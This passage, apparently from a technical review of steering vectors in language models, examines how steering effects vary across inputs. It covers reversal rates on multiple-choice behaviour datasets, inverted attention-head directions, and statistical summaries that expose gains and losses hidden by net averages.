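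The direction also adds noise, because even a fairly stable one depends somewhat on the examples used to compute it. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, directions computed from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the direction from 500 pairs for most of 36 datasets. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, which somewhat inflates the similarity. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.95, each vector has a component perpendicular to the other that is 31% of its own length. On an input that barely responds to the part the vectors share, that component could determine the sign of the effect.

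Changing how the examples are written matters far more. The same study computed directions from seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or a filled-in answer. Directions for the same dataset had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Mostly the same datasets were easy to steer across formats, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. The inputs that responded were much less consistent, and for some pairs the correlation across inputs was negative. So a list of the inputs that respond to steering applies to one particular vector and may not hold for the behaviour in general.

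The direction of a difference vector seems to depend more on the questions in the examples than on the instruction that accompanies them. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) compares difference vectors computed for every combination of an instruction template and a question. The question accounts for 42% of the variance in direction on average and the template for about 16%. The rest is specific to the combination. A difference of means averages over this variation, so a different set of questions could give a noticeably different vector, at least when the set is small.

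*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) includes this kind of noise among its 15 metrics for steering methods. Its "sample sensitivity" is the variation in a method's average gain across interventions built from different training subsets of the same size. Low sensitivity means that the average is stable, but the inputs that respond could still differ from one subset to the next. To check for that, an experimenter can compute two directions from separate halves of the training examples, apply both to every test input, and take the covariance between the two lists of effects.

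### Summaries of a set of effects

Once the effects are exact or have little noise, the remaining task is to describe them. Suppose an experimenter measures the logit effect on 100 prompts and finds +8 on 10 of them, +0.5 on 60 and −0.4 on 30.

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Average effect | 0.98 |
| Standard deviation | 2.39 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.24 |
| 95% interval for the average | 0.51 to 1.45 |
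| 5th and 25th percentiles | −0.4, −0.4 |
| Median | 0.5 |
| 75th and 95th percentiles | 0.5, 8 |
| Share reversed | 30% |
| Share of the net effect from the top tenth | 82% |
| Average without the top tenth | 0.20 |

The standard deviation measures how much the effects differ between prompts. Dividing it by the square root of the number of prompts gives the standard error, which measures how precisely the experiment estimates the average effect. With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions, the standard deviation would still be about 2.4, but the standard error would fall to 0.024. None of the 100 prompts has an effect between 0.74 and 1.22, though a reader could assume that most do if the result is written as "0.98 ± 0.24".

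The 95% interval applies to the wider population from which the 100 prompts came, and it is valid only if they are a fair sample of it. The average for these prompts themselves is exactly 0.98, with no uncertainty if the logits are deterministic. The interval mostly reflects uncertainty about how common the +8 prompts are, since the gap between those ten and the other 90 accounts for 97% of the variance. Another sample of 100 with five such prompts would average about 0.59, and one with fifteen would average about 1.37.

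The average effect is four standard errors above zero, so its confidence interval is clearly positive. But 90 of the 100 prompts have effects smaller than the average, and the typical effect is about half the average.

The standard deviation can mislead on its own, because readers tend to picture a bell curve. A bell curve with an average of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 2.39 would have about one prompt in ten with an effect of −2 or below. In the example, no prompt has an effect below −0.4. Quantiles avoid this problem because they can describe a distribution of any shape. The 5th percentile is the value that 5% of the effects fall below, and the median is the 50th percentile. Five quantiles are enough here to show that the effects have a long upper tail and a short lower one.

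The share of prompts with reversed effects counts an effect of −0.01 the same as an effect of −5, so a report should also give the size of the reversals, such as their average (−0.4 here) or a low percentile. The share also has sampling error. With 30 reversals in 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the population share is about 21% to 39%.

The top tenth's share of the net effect measures concentration. It is the sum of the largest 10% of effects divided by the sum of all effects, which in the example is 80 / 98, or about 82%. If every input had the same effect, the share would be 10%. Wide variation alone can raise it well above that, since a bell curve with the example's average and standard deviation would give about 53%. The example's share is higher still, so its effects are more concentrated than their spread alone would explain. The share can exceed 100% if the remaining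 effects have a negative sum, and it becomes meaningless as the average effect approaches zero.

The average without the top tenth is steadier and has the same units as the effect. It measures the average effect of steering on the other 90% of prompts, here 0.20 logits. Removing the largest values always lowers an average unless all the effects are equal, so it helps to compare this figure with an average that leaves out both the top and bottom tenths. In the example that average is 0.28, so most of the fall from 0.98 comes from the few large effects and not from trimming only one side.

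Sampling noise badly distorts both measures of concentration. In the set where every input goes from a 45% to a 55% chance of the behaviour, the true share of the top tenth is 10%. With ten responses of each kind, the tenth of inputs with the largest measured effects appear to supply about 48% of the net effect, and the average effect without them falls from 0.10 to 0.06. Picking the top tenth using half of the responses and measuring its share in the other half prevents the same noise from affecting both the choice and the measurement.

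The bootstrap gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for summaries whose error has no simple formula. The experimenter draws 100 prompts with replacement from the original 100, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, then recomputes the summary. After a thousand or more repetitions, the interval spans the middle 95% of the recomputed values. Each prompt's steered and unsteered results must stay together to preserve the pairing.

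### Tests for opposite signs and for yes-or-no outcomes

If the output is a deterministic logit, one input with a reversed effect proves that reversals occur. It takes more evidence to show that steering reverses on a whole kind of input, such as medical questions, including those outside the test set. If the output is sampled text, averaging over a group of inputs may be the only practical way to tell whether the effect is positive or negative.

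In 1985, Gail and Simon published a test, designed with clinical trials in mind, for whether a treatment helps some groups of patients and harms others. It does not test for the milder problem of a treatment that helps some groups more than others. For each group, the analyst divides the average effect by its standard error and squares the result, then adds up the squares separately for groups with positive and negative averages. The test uses the smaller total because showing that the effects differ in sign requires good evidence of both a positive and a negative effect. At the 5% level, that total has to exceed 2.71 for two groups, 4.23 for three or 5.43 for four.

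Suppose steering has these average effects on three topics:

| Topic | Average effect | Standard error | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | +1.5 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Law | +0.6 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Medicine | −0.5 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

The positive total is 18.1 and the negative total is 2.8, which is below the threshold of 4.23 (p is about 0.11). Someone who tested medicine alone for a negative effect would get a p-value just under 0.05 and might report a reversal. The threshold of 4.23 is stricter because any of the three topics could have come out negative by chance. An average of −0.7 on medicine would have been enough to exceed it.

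The analyst has to choose the groups before looking at the effects. Sorting the 100 prompts from the earlier example into those that went up and those that went down would always produce two groups with opposite signs. Trying many groupings until one passes is a subtler version of the same mistake, and Sechidis and colleagues warn that it produces findings that later trials can't replicate. They also note that trials designed to measure an overall effect are often too small to answer questions about subgroups, so failing to find opposite signs is weak evidence that all the groups respond alike.

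For yes-or-no outcomes, McNemar's test uses only the inputs whose label changed. Let b be the number that gained the behaviour under steering and c the number that lost it. If steering has no net effect, each change is equally likely to go either way, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c fair coin tosses. Wang describes the same calculation as a sign test on wins and losses, and gives an approximation for large counts:

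z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. When Jalal-Kamali removed the clarifying-question direction, the behaviour disappeared on 14 requests and appeared on 2. The approximation gives a z of −3, and the exact coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of 0.004.

A significant result shows that more inputs changed one way than the other, but not how lopsided the changes were. If 600 inputs gained the behaviour and 500 lost it, z would again be about 3, although 45% of the changes went the wrong way. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, only 2 of the 16 changes went the wrong way. The counts b and c therefore need to appear next to the p-value.

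They are also easy to misread when the model samples its answers. In the set where every input goes from 45% to 55%, one steered and one unsteered response per input would show about 30% of inputs gaining the behaviour and 20% losing it. McNemar's test would still be valid for the net effect, and would easily detect it with 1,000 inputs. But the roughly 200 inputs that lost the behaviour would all be false reversals, because steering made the behaviour more likely on every input.

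## How often the effect reverses in multiple-choice tests

Most of the evidence on inputs where the effect reverses comes from two-option questions scored by the logit difference. Tan and colleagues published the first input-by-input results of this kind in 2024, and later studies have largely reused their set-up.

Almost all of the 40 datasets came from the Model-Written Evaluations, a collection of questions written by a language model, with about 1,000 questions for each of more than 100 behaviours. Some behaviours are opinions, such as subscribing to utilitarianism. Others would matter more in a deployed AI system, such as seeking wealth, accepting a change to its goals, or taking a small reward now over a larger one later. A typical question presents a statement and asks whether the model would say it, with "Yes" and "No" as the options labelled A and B.

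Tan and colleagues studied Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each dataset, they computed a direction from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining half. They counted a test question as reversed if the slope of its logit difference over the seven strengths was negative.

### One peak or two

The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and every dataset had some negative ones. In datasets with a high median slope, such as the one on accepting a neutral change of goals, the slopes formed a single broad peak around the median. In datasets with a low median, such as the one on preferring an immediate reward, they more often formed two clusters with few questions in between, and in some datasets one of these clusters lay below zero. In several datasets, the effect reversed on almost half of the questions.

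Two clusters suggest that some property of the questions splits them into two groups. Tan and colleagues looked for that property, and some of what they found was unrelated to the behaviour.

### Answer letters and the word "Yes"

In many datasets the slope depended on which letter stood for the behaviour's answer. Steering worked better towards B in the dataset on neutral goal changes, and better towards A in a dataset on whether the model knows that it is a language model. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering usually worked better when "Yes" was the behaviour's answer, though this also varied between datasets. These two factors explained a large share of the variance between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

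This is surprising, because randomising the letters and words should have cancelled any component that only marked the letter A. Tan and colleagues do not explain how the bias persists.

A small model shows how much damage it can do. Suppose a direction raises the behaviour's answer by 0.5 logits on average and also pushes the model towards A by k logits, whatever A stands for. The effect is then 0.5 + k on questions where A is the behaviour's answer and 0.5 − k where B is. Suppose too that each letter goes with half of the questions, and that all other variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. These numbers are invented:

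| Push towards A (k) | Average effect | Reversed, behaviour is A | Reversed, behaviour is B | Reversed overall | Variance due to letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 11% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.4 | +0.5 | 1% | 40% | 21% | 50% |
| 0.8 | +0.5 | under 1% | 77% | 39% | 80% |
| 1.2 | +0.5 | under 1% | 96% | 48% | 90% |

The average effect stays at +0.5 throughout, because the push towards A helps on half of the questions exactly as much as it hurts on the other half. Once k exceeds 0.4, the distribution splits into two peaks. A letter bias alone could therefore produce both the two clusters and the reversal rates of almost half seen in the data. It clearly isn't the only cause, because the letters and words left much of the variance unexplained in many datasets.

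Language models often prefer one letter before any steering. The standard correction for this bias, subtracting the preference from the logits, does not change the per-input effect because it shifts the steered and unsteered scores by the same amount. Asking each question twice, with the letters swapped the second time, would work better. In the model above, the mean of the two effects is 0.5 and half the difference between them is k, so the experimenter can recover both values. Swapping letters would not remove the preference for "Yes", which requires rewriting the statement so that "No" becomes the behaviour's answer.

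Steering towards an answer's position may be a wider problem. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* also reports effects in its NormBank test that followed the answer's index more than its meaning.

### Agreement between models and between prompts

Mostly the same datasets were easy to steer in both models. The rank correlation between the two models' average slopes was 0.77, although the models differ in size, architecture and training data. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

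That correlation compares 40 averages from one model with 40 averages from another, so it doesn't show whether the same questions reversed in both. The variance of the slopes within a dataset was less consistent between the models, with a correlation of 0.47. Braun's comparison of prompt formats found that changing the format of the training examples can change which inputs respond, even within a single model. A list of reversed questions from Llama is therefore unlikely to hold for Qwen and would need to be retested.

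Tan and colleagues also tested directions under new prompts, for example by adding an instruction to show the behaviour or to avoid it. Steering mostly still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well under the original prompt, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The variance between questions fell only slightly. Directions transferred somewhat less well when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered answers more, though this relationship was weak (−0.26 in Llama, −0.46 in Qwen). If it holds up, it is a problem for practical steering, since people mostly want to steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

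### A third of inputs

Braun and colleagues later tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of these datasets. They measured the effect at a single strength of 1 instead of fitting a slope, so the two studies' counts of reversed inputs are not exactly comparable.

They built a direction for each dataset from each of seven prompt formats, using 250 training examples, and tested it on 500 questions. Every format had a positive effect when averaged over all the datasets, and none was clearly the best. The overall reversal rate of about a third covers rates from 3% to 50% in individual datasets. The longer account in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's master's thesis, breaks the results down by how well the datasets steer. The ranges below are over the seven formats:

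| Datasets | Average effect in logits | Inputs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | +2.12 to +3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | positive for every format | 29% to 43% |
| Six least steerable | negative for some formats | about half |

Even in the best datasets, between a tenth and almost a quarter of the inputs moved away from the behaviour's answer. The average effect in those datasets was +2.12 to +3.15, which would turn an even choice into a probability of 89% to 96% for that answer.

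The bottom row should be interpreted differently, because a rate near 50% is what we would expect from a direction that has nothing to do with the behaviour. Such a direction should reverse about half of the inputs, since it is no more likely to favour the behaviour's answer than the other one. The rate therefore doesn't show that the dataset contains two kinds of question with strong opposite effects. The size of the effects can help to distinguish these cases. If nearly all of them are close to zero, the direction does little. If they are large and of both signs, it does something, though possibly only to the answer letters.

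A reversal rate of a third is closer to chance (50%) than to perfect consistency (0%). But it pools datasets where steering mostly works with others where it does not work at all, so the rate in most individual datasets could be quite different.

### Two predictors of the reversal rate

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a dataset will steer, before anyone steers the model.

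The first is agreement among the difference vectors, one per training example. Braun and colleagues measured it as the average cosine similarity between these vectors and their mean, the steering direction v. It was high in the datasets where steering worked best and much lower in those where it worked worst, where some of the vectors were at right angles to v. When the vectors point in very different directions, their mean is a poor approximation of the change needed for any one example.

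The vectors' lengths give a rough idea of how scattered they are. In the thesis, individual vectors were typically about twice as long as their mean in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the vectors in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine similarity with the mean would be the inverse of that ratio, so about 0.5 (an angle of about 60°) in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 (more than 75°) in the least. So even in the most steerable datasets, the typical example's vector points well away from the direction the experimenter adds.

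The second predictor is how well the two classes separate along the direction. Braun projected the activations for both kinds of answer onto the line through the two class means, and computed

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the means of the projected activations with and without the behaviour, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a cut halfway between the means misclassifies about 31% of activations when d′ is 1 and about 2% when d′ is 4. In datasets that steered well, the classes formed tight, separate clusters. In those that steered badly, they overlapped heavily.

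Across the 36 datasets, both measures correlated significantly with the average effect and with the share of reversed inputs. Computing them requires no steering, so researchers can use them to predict in advance which datasets will have many reversals, but not which inputs within a dataset will reverse.

Braun calls the relationship correlational, and another result in the thesis supports that caution. Training prompts with an instruction or worked examples produced difference vectors that agreed much more closely. For some of these formats, ten training examples were enough to give nearly the same direction as the full set in most datasets. If scatter in the training vectors caused reversals, these formats should have produced far fewer of them, but they did no better overall. The test questions used the plain format, which may favour directions trained on it. Still, the result suggests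 that rewriting the training prompts can make the difference vectors agree more closely without making steering more reliable.

The thesis also reports that other lines through activation space separated the two classes completely, even in datasets where the difference of means did not. This is little evidence that the model represents those behaviours clearly along a different direction, because Braun fitted the lines to 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each and measured the separation on the same activations. With more dimensions than points, some line will almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing the lines on new activations would show whether they still separate the classes.

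Tan and colleagues emphasise answer letters and words in explaining the reversals. Braun treats the letter bias as one case of a more general problem, that different examples give different directions. The training format makes this plausible. If the answer that shows the behaviour is A in one example and B in the next, the letter's contribution to the difference vector changes sign between them, so the vectors point in different directions even if the behaviour's contribution is constant.

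### Prompts that barely move

Steering can also have little effect on a prompt without reversing. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) tested a method that sets the steering strength by how similar the prompt's concept is to the steering direction. They estimate that about a quarter of prompts resist steering at standard strengths, meaning the logit difference does not shift meaningfully. Elsewhere, they count a shift as effective if it is at least 0.2 logits in the intended direction.

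They call the resistant prompts "anti-steerable", although Tan and colleagues use that term for inputs on which the effect reverses. Increasing the steering strength might eventually move a prompt that has barely responded, but it would probably make the error larger on a reversed prompt.

Becker and colleagues found that more strength could overcome this resistance. Their method usually chose values between about 3 and 4. At a strength of 8, the logit difference almost always shifted, but the completions were often incoherent or off topic.

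The estimate of a quarter is probably optimistic for ordinary steering, because it is close to the paper's best results. In those results, 66% to 78% of cases moved the intended way, depending on the dataset, but Becker and colleagues reported only the most successful of several directions for each dataset. In nine of the ten datasets, that direction came from a different behaviour. The best direction for the short-term reward dataset, for example, came from questions about accepting harmful goals, and its cosine similarity to the dataset's own direction was −0.09. A direction chosen this way may have succeeded because of luck or a shared answer format.

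Plain steering with each dataset's own direction and one fixed strength moved only 35% to 54% of cases the intended way, around chance or worse. These figures are also uncertain, because the paper's tables give different values for several baselines, differing in one case by more than 20 percentage points. The figures are compatible with the high reversal rates in the earlier studies, but too unreliable to make those estimates more precise.

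### Directions that reverse on average

In all of these results, the average effect was usually positive and the reversals were exceptions. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) describes directions whose average effect is reversed. Adding such a direction suppresses the concept it was built from, and subtracting it promotes the concept.

These directions are in the outputs of attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a short vector, which the model converts to the residual stream's size and adds to the stream. Torop and colleagues computed a difference of means for each head's output. They measured how well this direction detects the concept by its AUC, which is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher along the direction than a text without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than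 guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

They tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B on five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness and willingness to accept harmful goals. For each model and concept, they steered every head with an AUC of at least 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness), one at a time, at more than 40 strengths. They discarded strengths that broke the output, for instance by making the model choose the same letter on more than 80% of questions. They then picked the three strongest inverted directions for each model and concept and measured them again on new questions.

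Most of the 45 inverted directions remained inverted. One direction for wealth-seeking in Qwen detected the concept almost perfectly (AUC 0.97), yet every increase in steering strength lowered the model's average wealth-seeking score. Torop and colleagues searched for the most extreme cases, so the count of 45 reflects their design. Strongly inverted directions exist in all 15 combinations of model and concept, but this search cannot establish what fraction of heads have one.

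This complicates Braun's second predictor, good separation between the classes. It went with fewer reversals in the residual stream, but in attention heads it doesn't guarantee even the sign of the average effect. A direction can detect a concept very well while the rest of the model uses that signal to suppress the behaviour. Torop and colleagues looked for traces of this in later heads that also detect the concept. Adding a regular direction made the concept look more present in those heads, and adding an inverted one made it look less present. The sign of that change alone correctly classified 81% of 90 directions, half of them inverted and half regular. They present it as a diagnostic, since it does not explain how the inversion arises.

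An inverted direction is easier to correct than one with mixed effects, because the experimenter can subtract it instead of adding it. Subtracting a direction that reverses on 35% of inputs would leave about 65% reversed. But Torop and colleagues report only averages over questions, so some of their inverted directions could also have mixed effects and would still fail on many inputs when subtracted.

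Adding a constant vector to an attention head's output also adds a constant vector to the residual stream, apart from any rescaling in between, because the model multiplies the head's output by a fixed matrix before adding it in. However, the resulting vector is not the residual stream's own difference of means, the direction that Tan and Braun tested. Torop's results are therefore a good reason to check the sign of any direction before using it, but they don't show that ordinary residual-stream directions are often inverted.

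### Larger models and free text

Tan's and Braun's results agree, but the studies are only partly independent because both computed directions in the same way, from the same collection of datasets, and steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13. That model dates from 2023 and is small by current standards. Braun expects similar results for other methods that add a fixed vector, but not necessarily for methods that transform the activation with a matrix, which can shift different inputs by different amounts.

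The forced choice between two letters is probably the biggest limitation. Tan and colleagues chose it because free text is hard to score objectively. They note that A and B consistently had the two highest logits, so other tokens received little probability, and that earlier work had found multiple-choice results to correlate with free text. This is decent support for using multiple choice to rank behaviours by their average response, but it doesn't show that the inputs that reverse with letters would also reverse in free text. Reversals caused by a push towards A or B cannot occur in the same form when the answer has no letter, so the rate in free text could well be lower. However, written responses can also go wrong in other ways, for example by drifting off topic.

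Torop and colleagues provide recent evidence from free text, again as averages. They compared an established method, which steers between 8 and 128 of the best-detecting heads at once with the same sign, to a version that flips the sign for the heads they had diagnosed as inverted. Another language model scored the responses. Flipping gave better results in 27 of 30 comparisons, with improvements from 0.9% to 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen. The two versions also differed in number of heads and steering strength, because Torop and colleagues tuned each one separately, so the flips may not account for all of the improvement.

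Without steering, Gemma's average truthfulness score was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original method, which left the signs uncorrected, was supposed to lower the score, but it ended at 0.75. The version with flipped signs lowered it to 0.65. The test had only 412 questions, so the rise to 0.75 could be noise, but the original method plainly failed to suppress truthfulness. The multiple-choice format therefore can't be the only reason steering fails or goes the wrong way, since uncorrected signs can also cause this.

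There is less evidence from larger models. Tan and colleagues added Gemma-2-2b and the much larger Llama-3.1-70b to their comparison of average slopes and found high correlations between all pairs of models. Datasets that are hard to steer in a small model therefore tend to be hard to steer in a large one. It is plausible that reversals are also common in large models on these datasets, but we cannot infer their rate from a correlation between averages.

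Jalal-Kamali's experiment on clarifying questions used free text and a 70-billion-parameter model, and no request reversed under the strongest positive push. But only the 20 requests that already drew a clarifying question could have reversed, by losing it, and zero reversals in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

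## Average effects carried by a minority of inputs

Many of the behaviours people want to steer have only two outcomes. A model refuses or complies, gets a fact right or wrong, asks a clarifying question or doesn't. The effect on one input is then +1, 0 or −1, and the average effect over n inputs is

A = (inputs that gained the behaviour − inputs that lost it) / n

When the outcome is yes or no, inputs whose outcome stays the same contribute nothing to the average effect, A, so a minority of inputs produces the whole average unless most inputs change. If A is 0.24 and no input lost the behaviour, 24% of inputs have an effect of +1 and 76% have an effect of 0. The tenth of inputs with the largest effects then accounts for 0.10 / 0.24, or about 42%, of the net effect. This share is 0.1 / A whenever A is positive and at least a tenth of inputs gained the behaviour, so in those cases it adds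 no information beyond A.

### Gains and losses behind a net figure

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug might do nothing for anyone, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If p₁ is the share of patients who survive with treatment and p₀ the share who survive without it, the trial only gives limits:

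max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share who benefit ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

In Mueller and Pearl's main example, 49% of patients survive with the drug and 21% without it, so the average effect is +0.28. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) shows from these rates that between 28% and 49% of patients benefit and between 0% and 21% are harmed. Mueller and Pearl narrow such ranges with data on patients who chose their own treatment. In a steering experiment, researchers can instead run every input with and without steering and count how many benefit and how many are harmed.

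In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) published such counts for medical triage. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of 144 descriptions of patients in danger and missed the other 79. The researchers computed a steering direction at each of two layers by subtracting the mean activation on missed cases from the mean on flagged ones. They also tried setting 20 internal features associated with danger to fixed values.

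| Intervention | Strength | Missed cases corrected | Flagged cases lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direction, layer 23 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Direction, layer 22 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Random direction | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Random direction | 5 | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| Direction, layer 22 | 5 | 16 | 5 | +11 |
| Direction, layer 23 | 10 | 19 | 4 | +15 |

Four of the interventions have an average effect of zero, but only the fixed features left every answer unchanged. The split into 65 flagged and 79 missed came from responses sampled at temperature 1, while the runs that added a direction used greedy decoding. The switch in decoding may therefore have caused some of the changes at strength 1, which would also explain why the random direction produced as many changes as the real ones.

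The best result, a net gain of 15, is an average effect of about +0.10. Steering corrected 19 answers, made 4 correct answers wrong, and left the other 121 unchanged. The same net gain could have come from 50 corrections and 35 losses, a difference that would matter a great deal to the patients. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) discusses a decision rule that gives harms extra weight. Under such a rule, steering is worthwhile here unless a loss counts for more than 4.75 times as much as a correction. With 50 corrections and 35 losses, that threshold would fall to 1.43 times.

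A small net change can also mean that few answers changed. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle and looked for directions that separate successful from unsuccessful reasoning. They steered the model on 256 problems with each kind of direction. A difference of means corrected 5 answers and spoiled 4, a vector optimised to make correct answers more likely corrected 5 and spoiled 3, and a classifier's direction corrected 3 and spoiled 7. At most 10 answers changed in any of these runs, so few opposing changes cancelled out. The steering still altered the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked, which the right-or-wrong score does not measure.

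Cancellation hides much more in an experiment by Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*. A model answers a question, the user replies that the answer seems wrong, and the model answers again. If a is the share of first answers that are right, k the share of those that the model abandons, and c the share of wrong first answers that it corrects, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Lee steered Qwen3-4B along a direction for keeping right answers. The abandonment rate k fell from 6.1% to zero and the correction rate c fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, but accuracy stayed the same. The model's first answers to general-knowledge questions were right about 66% of the time. At that accuracy, steering would have saved about 4 right answers per 100 questions and prevented about 4 corrections. Because these effects nearly cancel, accuracy alone doesn't show either of them, and k alone doesn't show the lost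 corrections.

The average effect depends on the weights a and 1 − a, which are easy to omit. In a second model, Basu and colleagues suppressed medical concepts, which corrected 17 of 85 missed cases but lost 25 of 47 flagged ones. They report a net effect of −33.2 percentage points by subtracting 53.2% from 20.0%, but those percentages have different denominators. Over all 132 cases, the average effect is (17 − 25) / 132, or about −6 percentage points.

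### Equal pushes that change few answers

A direction can change a model's answers on only a minority of inputs even when its effect inside the model is the same for every input. Suppose a model shows a behaviour whenever its logit difference, or margin, is above zero. Across a set of inputs, the margins are normally distributed with mean −3 and standard deviation 2, and the direction raises every margin by exactly 1.

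Before steering, zero lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so 6.7% of inputs show the behaviour. Steering moves the mean to −2, which puts zero one standard deviation above it, so 15.9% show the behaviour. Steering shifts every input by the same amount, but the answer changes only for the 9.2% that started between −1 and 0.

Another direction could add 10 to the margin of one input in ten, regardless of the size of that margin, and leave the rest unchanged. Its average effect is also +1, and it changes the answer on 9.3% of inputs.

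| | +1 on every input | +10 on one input in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in margin | +1 | +1 |
| Standard deviation of the shifts | 0 | 3 |
| Top tenth's share of the total shift | 10% | 100% |
| Average starting margin of inputs that change | −0.6 | −3.3 |
| Answers changed | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Answers changed at half the strength | 3.9% | 7.7% |
| Answers changed at double the strength | 24.2% | 9.3% |

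At the original strength, practically the same number of answers change whether steering shifts all inputs equally or shifts only a minority. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter needs each input's margin with and without steering. The shifts in margin are alike across inputs in the first case and zero for most inputs in the second. If only the answers are available, varying the strength helps, provided that the shifts grow roughly in proportion to it. Doubling the strength changes many more answers if all inputs shift equally, but hardly any more if most inputs don't shift at all.

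Free text has no single margin to measure, so the nearest substitute is the log-odds of the behaviour, estimated from repeated samples. This works poorly for inputs far from the boundary.

Hossain and colleagues give a general condition for an answer to change. With mᵢ as the starting margin, which is negative, and gᵢ · v as the rate at which adding the direction raises it, a small push changes the answer if

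α(gᵢ · v) > −mᵢ

An input can fail this test because it starts far below zero or because the direction barely moves it.

Hossain and colleagues' experiment also shows how the choice of inputs can hide losses. They steered questions on which the model preferred an outdated office-holder, so every changed answer was a gain. Random directions also changed many of these answers, which suggests that many of the questions started near the boundary. Adding the real direction on 200 other questions without this conflict between old and new facts changed between 30 and 43 answers, depending on the model. An experiment limited to failures would have missed those changes, because it includes no correct answers that steering could make wrong.

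A direction can have a large average effect on a model's next-token probabilities but almost no effect on the accuracy of its answers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B whether one thing causes another, then asked again with cause and effect swapped. They measured how much the model's next-token probabilities differed between the two versions. Removing one direction cut this difference by 96% on average over 30 pairs, while removing a random direction left it about the same. But when they pushed activations along the first direction, yes-or-no accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

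The comparison is imperfect because one test removed the direction and the other added to it. The accuracy change is a net figure that could hide gains and losses that cancel out, and the 96% is a mean that a few pairs could largely determine. Still, a model can answer "No" to both versions of a question with quite different confidence, and intervening on the direction could remove that difference without changing either answer.

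Some steering studies already compute a margin that would show whether a minority of inputs carries the average effect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) subtracts the score of the wrong answer that a user suggested from the score of the correct answer, and picks the layer and strength that improve this margin most on a development set. Choosing by the average improvement could favour a setting with a huge effect on a few questions over one with a modest effect on all of them. Saving the margin for each question would show whether this happened, without extra computation.

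### Two removal experiments, case by case

Removing a direction is a good test of whether a minority of inputs carries the average effect, because it shows which inputs depend on that direction without strengthening it. Two published experiments include enough detail to count individual changes.

| Model and direction removed | Inputs | Changed as intended | Partly corrected | Changed for the worse | Unchanged |
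|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first half | 50 | 14 | – | 2 | 34 |
| Llama, first half, random | 50 | 3 | – | 1 | 46 |
| Llama, second half | 50 | 18 | – | 0 | 32 |
| Llama, second half, random | 50 | 0 | – | 0 | 50 |
| Minerva, false word | 25 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Minerva, random | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The Llama rows come from Jalal-Kamali, who calls a reply that asks for clarification a derailed answer. Removing the direction was meant to stop such replies, so a request counts as changed for the worse if it derailed only after removal. Derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 of 50 in the first half and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the second. When a random direction was removed instead, the counts were 19 and 23. Each request served as a test once, so the halves can be added together. Of the 100 requests, 32 stopped derailing and 2 started.

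About a third of the 100 requests account for the entire effect. But only 44 derailed to begin with, and removing the direction stopped 32 of those (73%). Of the 66 requests that did not change, 54 had never derailed and 12 still derailed after the removal.

Jalal-Kamali's steering results make it unlikely that the direction matters only to that third. On the first 50 test requests, the strongest negative push produced no derailed answers and the strongest positive push produced 43. So at least 43 requests changed label between the two extremes, compared with 16 under removal. The rate of derailed answers also rose at every step, through 4%, 16%, 40%, 50% and 60%. This is roughly what we would expect if the direction pushed most requests the same way and they started at different distances from a boundary. The strongest pushes were about as long as the activation itself, so they show that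 the direction can change the answers, but not how much the model normally relies on it.

The random control in this experiment is weaker than it looks because removing a random direction probably changes the activation less than removing the fitted direction does. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, the activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1% of the activation's length, while its component along the fitted direction may be far larger. Removing a random direction still changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies.

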